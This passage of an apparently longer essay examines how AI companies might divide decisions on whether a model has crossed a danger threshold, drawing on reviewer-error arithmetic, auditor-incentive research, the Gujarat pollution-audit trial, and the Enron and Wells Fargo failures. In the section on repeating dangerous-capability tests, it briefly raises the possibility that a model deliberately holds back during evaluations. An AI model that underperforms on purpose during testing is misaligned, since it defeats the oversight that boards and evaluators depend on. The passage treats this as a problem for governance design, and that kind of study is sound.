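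The chief risk officer makes a precautionary determination that the model may have crossed the threshold. The research chief objects in writing that the biologists compared the model's help with no help, when the framework requires a comparison with the tools available in 2021. A good process has to include a hearing for a serious technical objection like this. The board's risk committee hears both sides within two days. It can overrule the chief risk officer if it gives written reasons, but here it lets the finding stand because two of the biologists had used the right comparison and still disagreed with each other.

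The CEO now chooses the response. The company has filters for dangerous biological questions, but its engineers need another four weeks to adapt them to the new model. A delay would lose sales and keep a useful product from customers who pose no danger. The CEO proposes to launch on the planned date with detailed laboratory help switched off, and to restore it for vetted institutions once the filters are ready. The testing team tries to get around the restriction and reports how often it succeeds. The risk committee accepts the remaining risk based on that evidence, with one director dissenting. The model launches on time, but the company loses some business from biotechnology firms.

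The outcome could easily have been worse for the company. If switching off laboratory help had not worked, the committee might have insisted on the four-week delay for a model that later work showed was harmless. A chief risk officer who loses nothing by delay may also keep asking for one more test, so the officer needs a deadline. The company then has to decide how to treat the model if the deadline passes without a finding. Treating it as below the threshold would reward the research chief for supplying data slowly, while treating it as possibly above would reward the chief risk officer for stalling, although the board can see that happening and ask why. Whether adding judges in this way reduces mistakes overall depends on how independent their errors are.

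A company of sixty people could not fill all these posts. Schuett suggests that a research lab without an audit team could give the third-line duties to at least one person. A small company could also buy audits from outside, as Monzo did. If it can separate only one power, the best one to separate is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. The research team could keep running the tests, while a technically qualified director, or an outside expert whom only the board can dismiss, decided what the results meant for the threshold. That person would need the right to have any test repeated. This is a much weaker safeguard than a separate testing team, but the person who most wants the launch would no longer make the final decision about the danger.

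Internal audit takes no part in these decisions, and it would be too slow to serve as a check before launch. Even a rapid review of six to eight weeks would finish after the launch, though probably before the next major model. Gomez and colleagues propose audit tests that apply here. Auditors look for times when the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for launches that went ahead despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns. They also compare decisions with the limits the company had set for itself.

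For this launch, the auditors would check whether the biologists had tested the same version that customers received. They would compare the testers' drafts with the report that reached the board, check that nobody had changed the trigger score after seeing the first result, and interview the tester who had doubted it. Some of the questions and answers could help someone make a weapon, so auditors with the right expertise would read those in a clean room. If the auditors found that the research chief's staff had withheld a higher score, they would tell the board, but they would not rule on whether the model's help was "meaningful".

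Neither arrangement covers what happened before the first test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about who approves this. In the example, hundreds of employees could have used the model for weeks before anyone measured its abilities in biology. To cover that period, the company would need to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold before allowing wide internal use. At that stage there is no launch date, but researchers are already impatient to use the model.

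## What theory and experiments say about dividing a decision

Anyone who judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can miss a crossing or raise a false alarm. Adding a second judge changes how often the company makes each mistake, and whether this helps depends largely on what happens when the two judges disagree.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), compares two extreme ways for an organisation to choose between good and bad projects when the people judging them sometimes make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one person's approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. If the project is the launch of an AI model with ordinary safeguards, a hierarchy gives every reviewer a veto.

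### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of real crossings and raise a false alarm on 10% of models below the threshold. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true ones for AI. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and that a finding of "crossed" halts the launch until the company has added safeguards.

If either reviewer can halt the launch, a model that has crossed the threshold is launched only when both miss the crossing, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But a model below the threshold goes ahead only when both clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so false alarms rise to 19%. If both must agree to halt, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real crossings and miss 36%, while false alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

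| Arrangement | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can halt | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to halt | 36% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, either can halt, but the second copies the first half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A company that adds a second reviewer and then acts only when both agree there is a crossing misses almost twice as many crossings as it did with one reviewer. It could easily present this to outsiders as an extra safeguard. On these numbers, a company that requires two signatures for a halt misses nine times as many crossings as one that requires two signatures for a launch, though the rules sound similar.

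The value of giving each reviewer a veto depends on how often models cross the threshold and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If ten of 100 models have crossed, a single reviewer misses two of them and raises nine false alarms. Two reviewers with a veto each miss 0.4 on average and raise about 17 false alarms. The second veto therefore prevents 1.6 misses but adds about eight false alarms, or roughly five for each miss prevented. The company should want the second veto if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a needless halt. If only one model in 100 has crossed, a miss would have to be more than about 56 times as harmful.

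Most missed crossings would probably never lead to an attack, so comparing 56 short delays with an attack that kills thousands may make the delays seem more acceptable than they are. The arithmetic also leaves out that people who have sat through several false alarms start to take the next one less seriously.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, asking how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree when every extra evaluation costs money. In the example, three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one reviewer, although they still miss more crossings than two reviewers with a veto each. A company would have to find three people who are qualified to judge and who don't all think alike.

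### When the second opinion is the first one again

If the second reviewer copies the first on half of the models, the company gets only one independent opinion on those models. The miss rate with a veto then averages 12%, halfway between the 20% for one opinion and the 4% for two independent ones. A second reviewer who reads a confident report before looking at the data, or who trained under the person who wrote it, will tend to repeat its mistakes even without meaning to copy.

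A second reader also helps less when both readers rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 real crossings the tests fail to reveal the dangerous ability, so nobody reading the results could spot it, and that a reader misjudges 10 of the other 90. One reader then misses 20 crossings. A second reader with a veto catches almost all of the misjudged crossings but none of the 10 that the tests failed to reveal, so about 11 are still missed. Ten more readers could not bring that number below 10. The company would do better to pay someone else to run new tests than to add another reader.

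Blurred responsibility, which the UK's banking commission criticised in the three lines model, can cancel the gain from adding a second reviewer. If each reviewer relies on the other and starts to miss 45% of crossings, the two together miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, the same as a single reviewer working alone.

### Appointing people to disagree

A reviewer's accuracy depends on effort, which is hard for an employer to see. A tester who spent a month trying and failing to draw out a dangerous ability may submit nearly the same report as one who gave up after two days. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate people to search for evidence when their employer can reward them only according to the decision that follows. They proposed appointing two people to argue opposite sides, like the lawyers in a trial, instead of one neutral investigator.

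An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. A company plans to launch a model with moderate restrictions. It will hold the model back if it gets strong evidence of danger, and drop the restrictions if it gets strong evidence of safety. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds 40% of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the company sticks to its plan.

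Suppose one investigator can search for evidence on both sides of a decision and earns a bonus whenever the evidence changes the plan. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both raises that only to 48%, because the second search sometimes cancels out the first, so the investigator has little reason to do it. Now suppose two advocates search one side each, and each earns the bonus only if their own side wins. If both search, each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. Searching therefore raises each advocate's chance of the bonus by 24 percentage points, compared with eight for the investigator's second search, so the same bonus gives three times the incentive.

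One drawback of advocates is that they hide evidence that hurts their side. This matters less if the opponent can find the same evidence, as a defence lawyer can by questioning the prosecution's witnesses. In an AI company, the team that wants to launch could have an advantage because it trained the model and holds the data. The advocate arguing that the model is dangerous would need equal access to it and a budget for tests.

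The company would also need a judge who belongs to neither side. A chief risk officer who argues that a model has crossed the threshold should not also decide whether it has. The head of testing could argue that case instead and the research chief could argue against it, leaving the chief risk officer to decide.

### Checkers who stop checking

In a model published in 1986, Tirole examined deals between a supervisor and a worker. An owner hires the supervisor to report on the worker, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money. The worker can pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker would pay to hide it, or by reducing what the worker stands to lose.

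Few people in an AI company would offer a colleague cash, but an executive can offer a promotion or a place on the next big project. Testers who own shares may also gain from a launch even if nobody offers them anything. To outbid these rewards, the company would have to pay large sums for findings of danger, which would encourage false alarms. The company can avoid that problem by reducing the research chief's stake in the launch, for instance by not tying bonuses to a launch date.

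Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added an earlier deal in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. They showed that the owner can ignore this possibility if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Tests for dangerous abilities are often expensive and inconclusive, so an AI company can't assume it is safe to ignore such deals.

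A deal not to run a test is also harder to detect afterwards than a deal to hide a result, because only a test that was run can leave a trace in the logs. Requiring testers to report all their results would not prevent such a deal, but setting a minimum amount of testing before the work begins would make it harder to keep.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit yearly emissions audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably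 not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator at 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

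Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, and they placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineers repeated the measurements, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported differently in each, so the improvement was not only due to recruiting more honest firms. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

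Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

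An honest audit report could lead to serious penalties for a plant in Gujarat. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Those penalties stayed in place, yet auditors became more truthful once the plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers checked their work. Anthropic, by contrast, responded to pressure on its own staff by making the consequences of a finding less severe.

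Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat visits would achieve little if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. An AI company that copied only the easiest part, such as paying evaluators from a central budget, should not expect an improvement close to 80%.

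### Repeating a test for danger

An AI company's board could do some of what the researchers did in Gujarat. It could choose the outside evaluators, pay them from a budget outside the research chief's control, and order unannounced repeat tests. Random assignment would be harder, because far fewer organisations can test a model for biological weapons risk than the 42 audit firms that were working in the trial's sample in its first year.

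The repeat measurements transfer least well to AI. The engineers could sample the same chimney with the same technology and get a number that the researchers could treat as the truth. A test for dangerous abilities has no such reference, so repeating it can expose an underestimate but cannot confirm that a low score is right. If a second team gets a higher score, the model can do more than the first team reported, although the first team may have been honest and simply less skilled. If the second team gets the same low score, both teams may have failed to draw the ability out, or the model may have held back both times.

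Paying teams for accuracy has the same weakness. If two teams earned a bonus for matching each other's results, both could collect it by running the same quick, standard test. The company could instead reward a team for showing that the model has an ability the other team missed, provided that a third person could reproduce the result.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company could train a hidden but harmless ability into a copy of a model and see whether its testers discover it. The test would measure their skill and effort against a known answer. The company would learn less about whether they could find an ability nobody had planted, and nothing about how they would interpret an ambiguous result.

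### Bias without dishonesty

Many of the Gujarat auditors invented numbers, but a loosely worded threshold leaves room for bias even when nobody makes anything up. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call their explanation moral seduction theory. A 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, as summarised by Management And Accounting Web, argues that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

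Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. They recruited 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half the auditors that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and told the others that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21%.

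The gap is modest, and on a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, the difference was not statistically significant. But a real client might well have more influence, because these cases were hypothetical, nobody's fee depended on the answer, and the auditors had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and the auditors had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a scandal.

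Some of the auditors had to work out their own answer before judging the company's, and this made no detectable difference. An AI company might ask a second reviewer to write down a view before reading the first reviewer's report. That could reduce copying, but on this evidence it would not stop the reviewer from favouring whoever hired them.

In two more experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, Moore and colleagues tested whether people can take one side and then judge fairly. The volunteers worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters their own impartial estimate and earned extra money if it was close to the panel's.

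In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $130,000, but their estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's.

Some advisers earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business, but these incentives made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the other experiment, all the advisers earned a flat fee, and the bias appeared again whether or not they had got to know their client. Each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six groups, too few to rule out a modest effect of money, but the results suggest that removing a financial stake leaves some bias behind. Someone who has argued for or against a launch should not go on to judge the model's danger, even with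 the best intentions.

Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties would solve the problem, because people cannot correct for a bias they underestimate, and because the client is a more immediate concern than punishment. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore also warned that disclosing a conflict of interest could make the bias worse. An AI company should therefore not rely much on a signed statement from the research chief that the finding was objective.

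Scholars disagree about how much reform such research justifies. Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's caution was reasonable, because an eight-point gap on hypothetical cases is weak support for reorganising a profession. The effect in Gujarat was much larger, but auditors there fabricated readings, so it does not show how much unconscious bias a reform could remove. Weaker evidence is enough to justify an AI company giving the determination to someone outside the launch team, because that change is far easier to make.

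### An unexpected effect of reporting to the board

Internal auditors are supposed to gain independence by reporting to the board instead of to managers. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this by having 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud and report either to management or to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees audits. The auditors rated the risk lower when they reported to the committee. Norman and colleagues attribute this to a sense of personal threat, which was stronger when auditors had to report a high rating directly to the committee.

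One plausible reason is that an auditor can discuss a suspicion quietly with a manager and correct a mistake. Reporting it to the directors can put the manager's job at risk, and the auditor may still have to work with that manager afterwards.

The effect could be weaker in an AI company, because a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold, unlike a report of fraud, does not accuse anybody of a crime. But a risk officer who tells the directors that a launch should wait is still contradicting the chief executive they appointed, and may soften the message. The experiment suggests that letting someone report directly to the board will not by itself make them candid. A single experiment is not a good enough reason, however, to send findings about a model's danger only to managers, who have more to gain from hiding them.

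Norman and colleagues also had auditors break fraud risk into parts, and this did not bring the expected benefits either. A company that turns its determinations into a checklist to make them more honest could be disappointed too.

Making the report routine might help more. If the testers' full results for every model go to the directors and executives at the same time, whatever the scores, no tester has to decide to go over a manager's head. Internal audit could check a year later whether testers who had raised alarms received smaller pay rises or worse assignments than their colleagues.

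## Enron and Wells Fargo: how internal checks lost their independence

When the energy company Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001, it had a chief risk officer, an audit committee of directors and one of the world's largest accounting firms to check its books. Wells Fargo, one of the biggest American banks, had all three lines of the three lines model between 2013 and 2016, while its branch staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. At both companies, some of the people whose job was to object did not, and others objected without success.

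Some of the official accounts come from interested parties. Enron's board commissioned the investigation reported in Powers (2002), which was led by a law school dean who joined the board for that purpose. One member of the investigating committee, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee before Enron collapsed. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 directors, and its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), was harsher on the board. Four Wells Fargo directors oversaw the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) and released it two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them. A critical commentary, *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), treated it as an in-house analysis that was independent only in name.

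### Enron's finance chief on both sides of a deal

In the late 1990s Enron wanted to move power plants and other slow-earning assets off its books but struggled to find buyers. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, offered to set up private investment funds, known as LJM, to do business with Enron. This gave him a conflict of interest, because he would profit at his employer's expense if LJM paid Enron less. Some of the sales were barely sales, because Enron bought the assets back in five of seven cases, sometimes within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, which summarises Powers's findings.

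Enron's code of conduct barred officers from profiting from a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman found that this would not harm Enron. The board endorsed such a finding for the first LJM fund in June 1999, during a telephone meeting of about an hour that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet. It approved two more funds in October 1999 and October 2000.

The directors knew about the conflict of interest. They accepted it because Fastow understood the assets and could close deals faster than an outsider, and they relied on controls to keep the prices fair. An AI company could give the same reason for letting its research chief judge how dangerous a model is.

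Enron's controls on the LJM deals were weaker than they looked. The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, had to review every deal, and a board committee reviewed the deals once a year. In 2000 the board was told that Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, approved them too. Powers found that Causey mainly checked whether the right business units had signed, and that Buy saw his job as narrower than the board had reason to believe. Skilling's signature was missing from many of the approval forms. Nobody in management took primary responsibility for protecting Enron, so the three senior reviewers gave it little protection.

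### The people who objected

Buy ran a risk assessment group of about 150 people. It analysed large deals and could advise against them, but executives could go ahead anyway. In 1999, Vincent Kaminski, a mathematician who led a research team in the group, objected to a transaction with the first LJM fund. Skilling then moved the team out of the risk group. Kaminski later testified that Skilling had passed on complaints that the team was behaving like police.

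Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, reported to Fastow and also had to negotiate against Fastow's funds. In March 2000 McMahon told Skilling that the arrangement was unworkable and put pressure on staff whose bonuses Fastow could influence. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's own pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron. The next treasurer, Ben Glisan, had put about $5,800 into a partnership linked to LJM and received roughly $1 million within weeks.

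Neither move proves retaliation, since companies routinely reorganise teams and reassign executives. But whatever Skilling's motive, each move left one fewer sceptic in a position to question Fastow's deals.

### What Enron's directors did not ask

Enron's directors were experienced, and several were experts in accounting or finance. Even so, they could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. They dealt regularly with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without management. Enron valued their pay at about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that financial ties between Enron and some directors had also compromised the board's independence.

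In October 2000 the board's finance committee asked its compensation committee to look at what Fastow was earning from LJM. The compensation committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, asked an Enron official for the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow. He never received the figures and let the matter drop. A year later, after newspapers began reporting on the partnerships, directors asked Fastow directly and learned that he had made about $45 million from them.

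The subcommittee listed more than a dozen warnings that the board had received over three years. In February 1999, Enron's auditors told the audit committee that some of the company's accounting practices "push limits" and were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. By October 2000, affiliates outside Enron's financial statements held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron considered its own.

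Directors replied that management and the auditors had misled them. The subcommittee accepted that this had sometimes happened, but concluded that the directors had received enough information to act. Powers likewise excused the board for what others had hidden from it, but not for failing to question what it was told.

### One firm, two audits

Arthur Andersen was Enron's external auditor, responsible for telling shareholders whether the company's accounts were fair. During the 1990s Andersen also took over much of Enron's internal audit work and advised Enron on how to structure transactions. So when it audited the accounts, it was often judging controls it had tested and deals it had helped to design. One set of deals, called the Raptors, was meant to protect Enron against losses in the value of its investments but relied largely on Enron's own shares. Andersen charged more than $1 million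 for its help with the Raptors and then approved the accounting, which it later decided was wrong.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Powers concluded that Andersen had failed in its duty to tell the board about its concerns over the controls on Enron's deals with insiders.

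Andersen's handling of Carl Bass is stronger evidence that it sold its opinion than its fees are, because a large client pays large fees even to an honest auditor. Bass belonged to a group of Andersen specialists whom other partners consulted on difficult questions, and he objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments. Andersen allowed the partners who served a client to overrule these specialists, and the Enron team did so. In March 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

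This is the part of the Enron case that most resembles a dispute over a danger threshold. Bass and the Enron team disagreed about how a loosely worded standard applied to complicated facts. Andersen had the expertise to settle the question, but it left the decision to the partners who would have to explain an unwelcome answer to the client.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It prohibits a public company's external auditor from also doing the company's internal audit, keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or performing management functions. The auditor can do some other work, such as tax advice, if the audit committee approves it in advance. The audit partner in charge has to change every five years. The act also made the audit committee, composed entirely of independent directors, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing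 the external auditor, and for giving employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

Under the act, a company still chooses and pays its auditor, although the directors now control the choice instead of the managers. Duflo and colleagues went further than Congress in Gujarat, where a central fund paid the auditors and the factories had no say in who they were. The equivalent rule for an AI company would bar a firm that helped build a model's safeguards from also giving the board assurance on them, but would still let the company choose who gives that assurance.

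### Wells Fargo's risk officer for the branches

Wells Fargo's Community Bank division ran more than 6,000 branches and set its staff demanding sales goals. To meet the goals, thousands of employees opened accounts without customers' consent, moved customers' money without permission or falsified customers' personal details. Regulators and journalists have estimated that millions of accounts were potentially unauthorised, and one widely quoted figure is about 3.5 million. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* notes that lawyers for former executives dispute the method behind such estimates. It is undisputed that the bank fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct over five years.

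Claudia Russ Anderson was the group risk officer of Wells Fargo's Community Bank from 2004 to 2016. She reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division and its sales programme, and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer. Wells Fargo's directors blamed a decentralised structure in which head office deferred to the people running each business. The chief risk officer had little authority to compel the Community Bank to act and had to rely on persuasion.

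The OCC, which regulates national banks, placed Russ Anderson's post in the first line, among the people who run the business, though the job title alone could have suggested the second line, which is supposed to challenge the business. An AI company could create the same confusion by giving the title "head of model risk" to someone who works for the research chief.

The Community Bank used software to look for patterns that suggested misconduct. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* alleges that managers set the software to flag only the most extreme 0.01% of employees, later widened to 0.05%. Russ Anderson disputed all the charges. A cut-off like this may start as a reasonable way to deal with limited staff. But whoever sets it also decides how large the problem will appear, and the same is true of whoever sets the score that triggers further testing of an AI model.

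In a separate January 2025 decision, which it later set aside, the OCC said Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the sales goals or put effective controls in place, and had given examiners false or incomplete information. The OCC also alleged that in May 2015 Russ Anderson had successfully pressed for dismissal figures to be deleted from a memo for a committee of the bank's board. The board said it did not learn of the 5,300 firings until regulators announced penalties in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

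### An auditor who did report to the board

The branch risk officer's reporting line was an obvious weakness, but the chief auditor, David Julian, had the direct access to directors that the IIA, the internal auditors' association, recommends. He reported to the chair of the board's audit and examination committee and regularly attended board meetings. His department's charter covered fraud and pay incentives.

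The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) nevertheless found that internal audit had failed for years to examine the bank's best-known problem. In 2013 the head of the bank's internal investigations told the auditors that sales integrity was the top concern, and the Los Angeles Times published two articles about misconduct in the branches. Julian read both and raised the subject with a committee of managers that October. From 2014 to 2016, the committee almost always ranked sales conduct among the bank's top five risks.

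The OCC considered the 2013 audit coverage sufficient. In 2014, the auditors examined sales by telephone and online, but not how branch staff opened accounts. They planned one audit for 2015 that would have covered sales practices in the branches, but in October 2015 Paul McLinko, the executive responsible for auditing the Community Bank, approved removing sales practices from it.

No one told the directors that the auditors had narrowed the audit. In July 2015 the audit committee received a report that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices". The committee received the same wording in November 2015 and February 2016, after the scope had changed. Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016. Later reports described the audit as a review of account opening and no longer mentioned sales practices, but they did not point out that the scope had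 changed.

Directors could easily have taken the absence of bad findings as good news. Julian's annual assessments for 2013, 2014 and 2015 praised the Community Bank's controls and culture. In May 2015, according to the OCC, Julian told the board's risk committee that several audits had found nothing systemic. That could be literally true of audits that had never examined how branch staff opened accounts. In October 2015 the audit department privately rated the management of sales risk as needing improvement, but the board did not hear of a poor rating until May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

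A report that testers found no dangerous ability in biology could mislead an AI company's board in the same way. To avoid this, the report would need to list the tests that staff planned and then dropped, and who agreed to drop them. A single sentence about the change of scope in November 2015 would have given Wells Fargo's directors a reason to ask why it was made.

### The auditor as partner

McLinko wanted Community Bank managers to "consider us more of a partner" than an auditor. The OCC found that McLinko promised Tolstedt and Russ Anderson there would be no surprises in reports to the board's committees. Russ Anderson edited a draft audit report, and her changes appeared in the final version. McLinko also told Russ Anderson what came up in meetings with the OCC, and once asked her not to mention certain subjects together when she spoke to the regulator.

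Some contact of this kind is useful. Auditors normally show a draft to the people they have audited, who may spot a factual mistake, and people may not volunteer information to a hostile auditor. But it can be hard to tell a correction from a negotiation, which is a good reason to let an AI company's research chief attach comments to the testers' report but not edit it.

Julian was also supposed to give a view on risk when a committee recommended bonuses for senior executives. In its 2016 memo, the committee rated the Community Bank's executives as satisfactory on sales practices and proposed cutting Russ Anderson's incentive pay by 4%, or $9,100. By then the OCC had issued five formal demands for improvements to how the bank managed sales practices, an outside consultant had criticised the controls, and Julian's own department had privately given its poor rating. The OCC found no evidence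 that Julian had raised any of this with the committee.

### The defence, and what became of the penalties

Julian and McLinko denied wrongdoing. They argued that the OCC had judged them by the wrong professional standards and that their experts had found their work acceptable under the IIA's standards. Julian said that auditors had used "business monitoring", or following a division's reports and meetings without testing its controls, and that this was appropriate while the bank was changing those controls. He also pointed to a plan for 100,000 hours of audit work in 2016.

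The OCC replied that monitoring might reveal a risk, but everyone already knew about this one, and monitoring could not establish whether the controls worked. It accepted that monitoring has uses, but not that a bank could rely on it for years instead of testing a high-risk area. It added that the number of hours did not matter if none of them were spent on account opening in the branches.

Both auditors argued that they had no duty to repeat what the board or other executives already knew, since too many warnings would bury the important ones. The worry is reasonable in general, since a board that receives every test result for an AI model might miss the one that matters. It is less convincing here because the misconduct continued for nearly four years and the auditors' reports were reassuring. A director who reads about a problem in the newspaper and then hears from the chief auditor that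 controls are sound will probably give the auditor's report more weight.

McLinko's expert witness testified that McLinko could properly leave the planning of audits to the managers below him and let Julian decide what the board should hear. Julian said that McLinko had not told him about the narrowed audit. Each claim may be defensible, but together they left nobody responsible for making sure an auditor looked at the branches.

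The OCC imposed penalties on all three executives in January 2025. They appealed, and the OCC settled with each of them before a court ruled.

| Executive | OCC's order, January 2025 | Settlement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 (April) |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 (April) |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, Community Bank risk officer | $10 million and a ban from banking | No penalty and no ban (October) |

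The OCC originally sought $2 million from Julian, $500,000 from McLinko and $5 million from Russ Anderson. All three settled without admitting the allegations. McLinko's lawyer, quoted in Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), said the OCC chose to settle when it finally had to make its case before a federal court. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) with Russ Anderson set aside the January decision and states that it is not a ruling on the merits. It requires Russ Anderson to show the order to the head of any bank before taking a job there.

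Russ Anderson told American Banker that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks and in some cases was better at finding misconduct. The bank had 6,000 branches, so 5,300 dismissals in five years came to less than one per branch per year. She also said that the OCC had paid little attention to the issue until the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. Her lawyer called the hearing the most unfair he had experienced in an American courtroom.

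An OCC spokesperson said every action had been "warranted and fully supported". According to the OCC (2025), eight other former executives had already paid a total of $43,175,000. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Christopher McNeil, the retired administrative judge who heard the three cases, speculated that the agency had settled cheaply because it did not expect the appeals courts to support it.

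The small settlements neither clear the three executives nor confirm the findings against them. The OCC both brought the charges and made the final decision, and it needed to find only that its version was more likely true than not. Its findings about Russ Anderson no longer stand, so they are best treated as allegations. The case against the auditors relies more on documents written at the time. Audit plans and committee reports show what the auditors covered and what the directors heard, and in September 2016 Julian wrote "I don't think we did" about testing for such activity in the Community Bank.

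### How the two failures compare

The table compares the two companies. Its entries on Wells Fargo's auditors rely on the OCC's findings, which the auditors did not admit.

| Weakness | Enron | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Dual roles | Fastow worked for Enron and ran the funds it traded with; Andersen audited deals it had advised on | The executive auditing the branches acted as a partner to their managers |
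| Reporting lines | The treasurer had to negotiate against his own boss's funds | The branch risk officer answered to the head of the branches; the chief auditor answered to the board |
| Pay | Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | Branch staff had to meet sales goals; bonus reviews barely touched the risk officer |
| Deference | Directors trusted senior officers to police a conflict they had approved | Head office let the heads of businesses run their own risk controls |
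| What the board did not learn in time | Fastow's earnings and some of Andersen's doubts | The number of dismissals and the narrowing of the branch audit |

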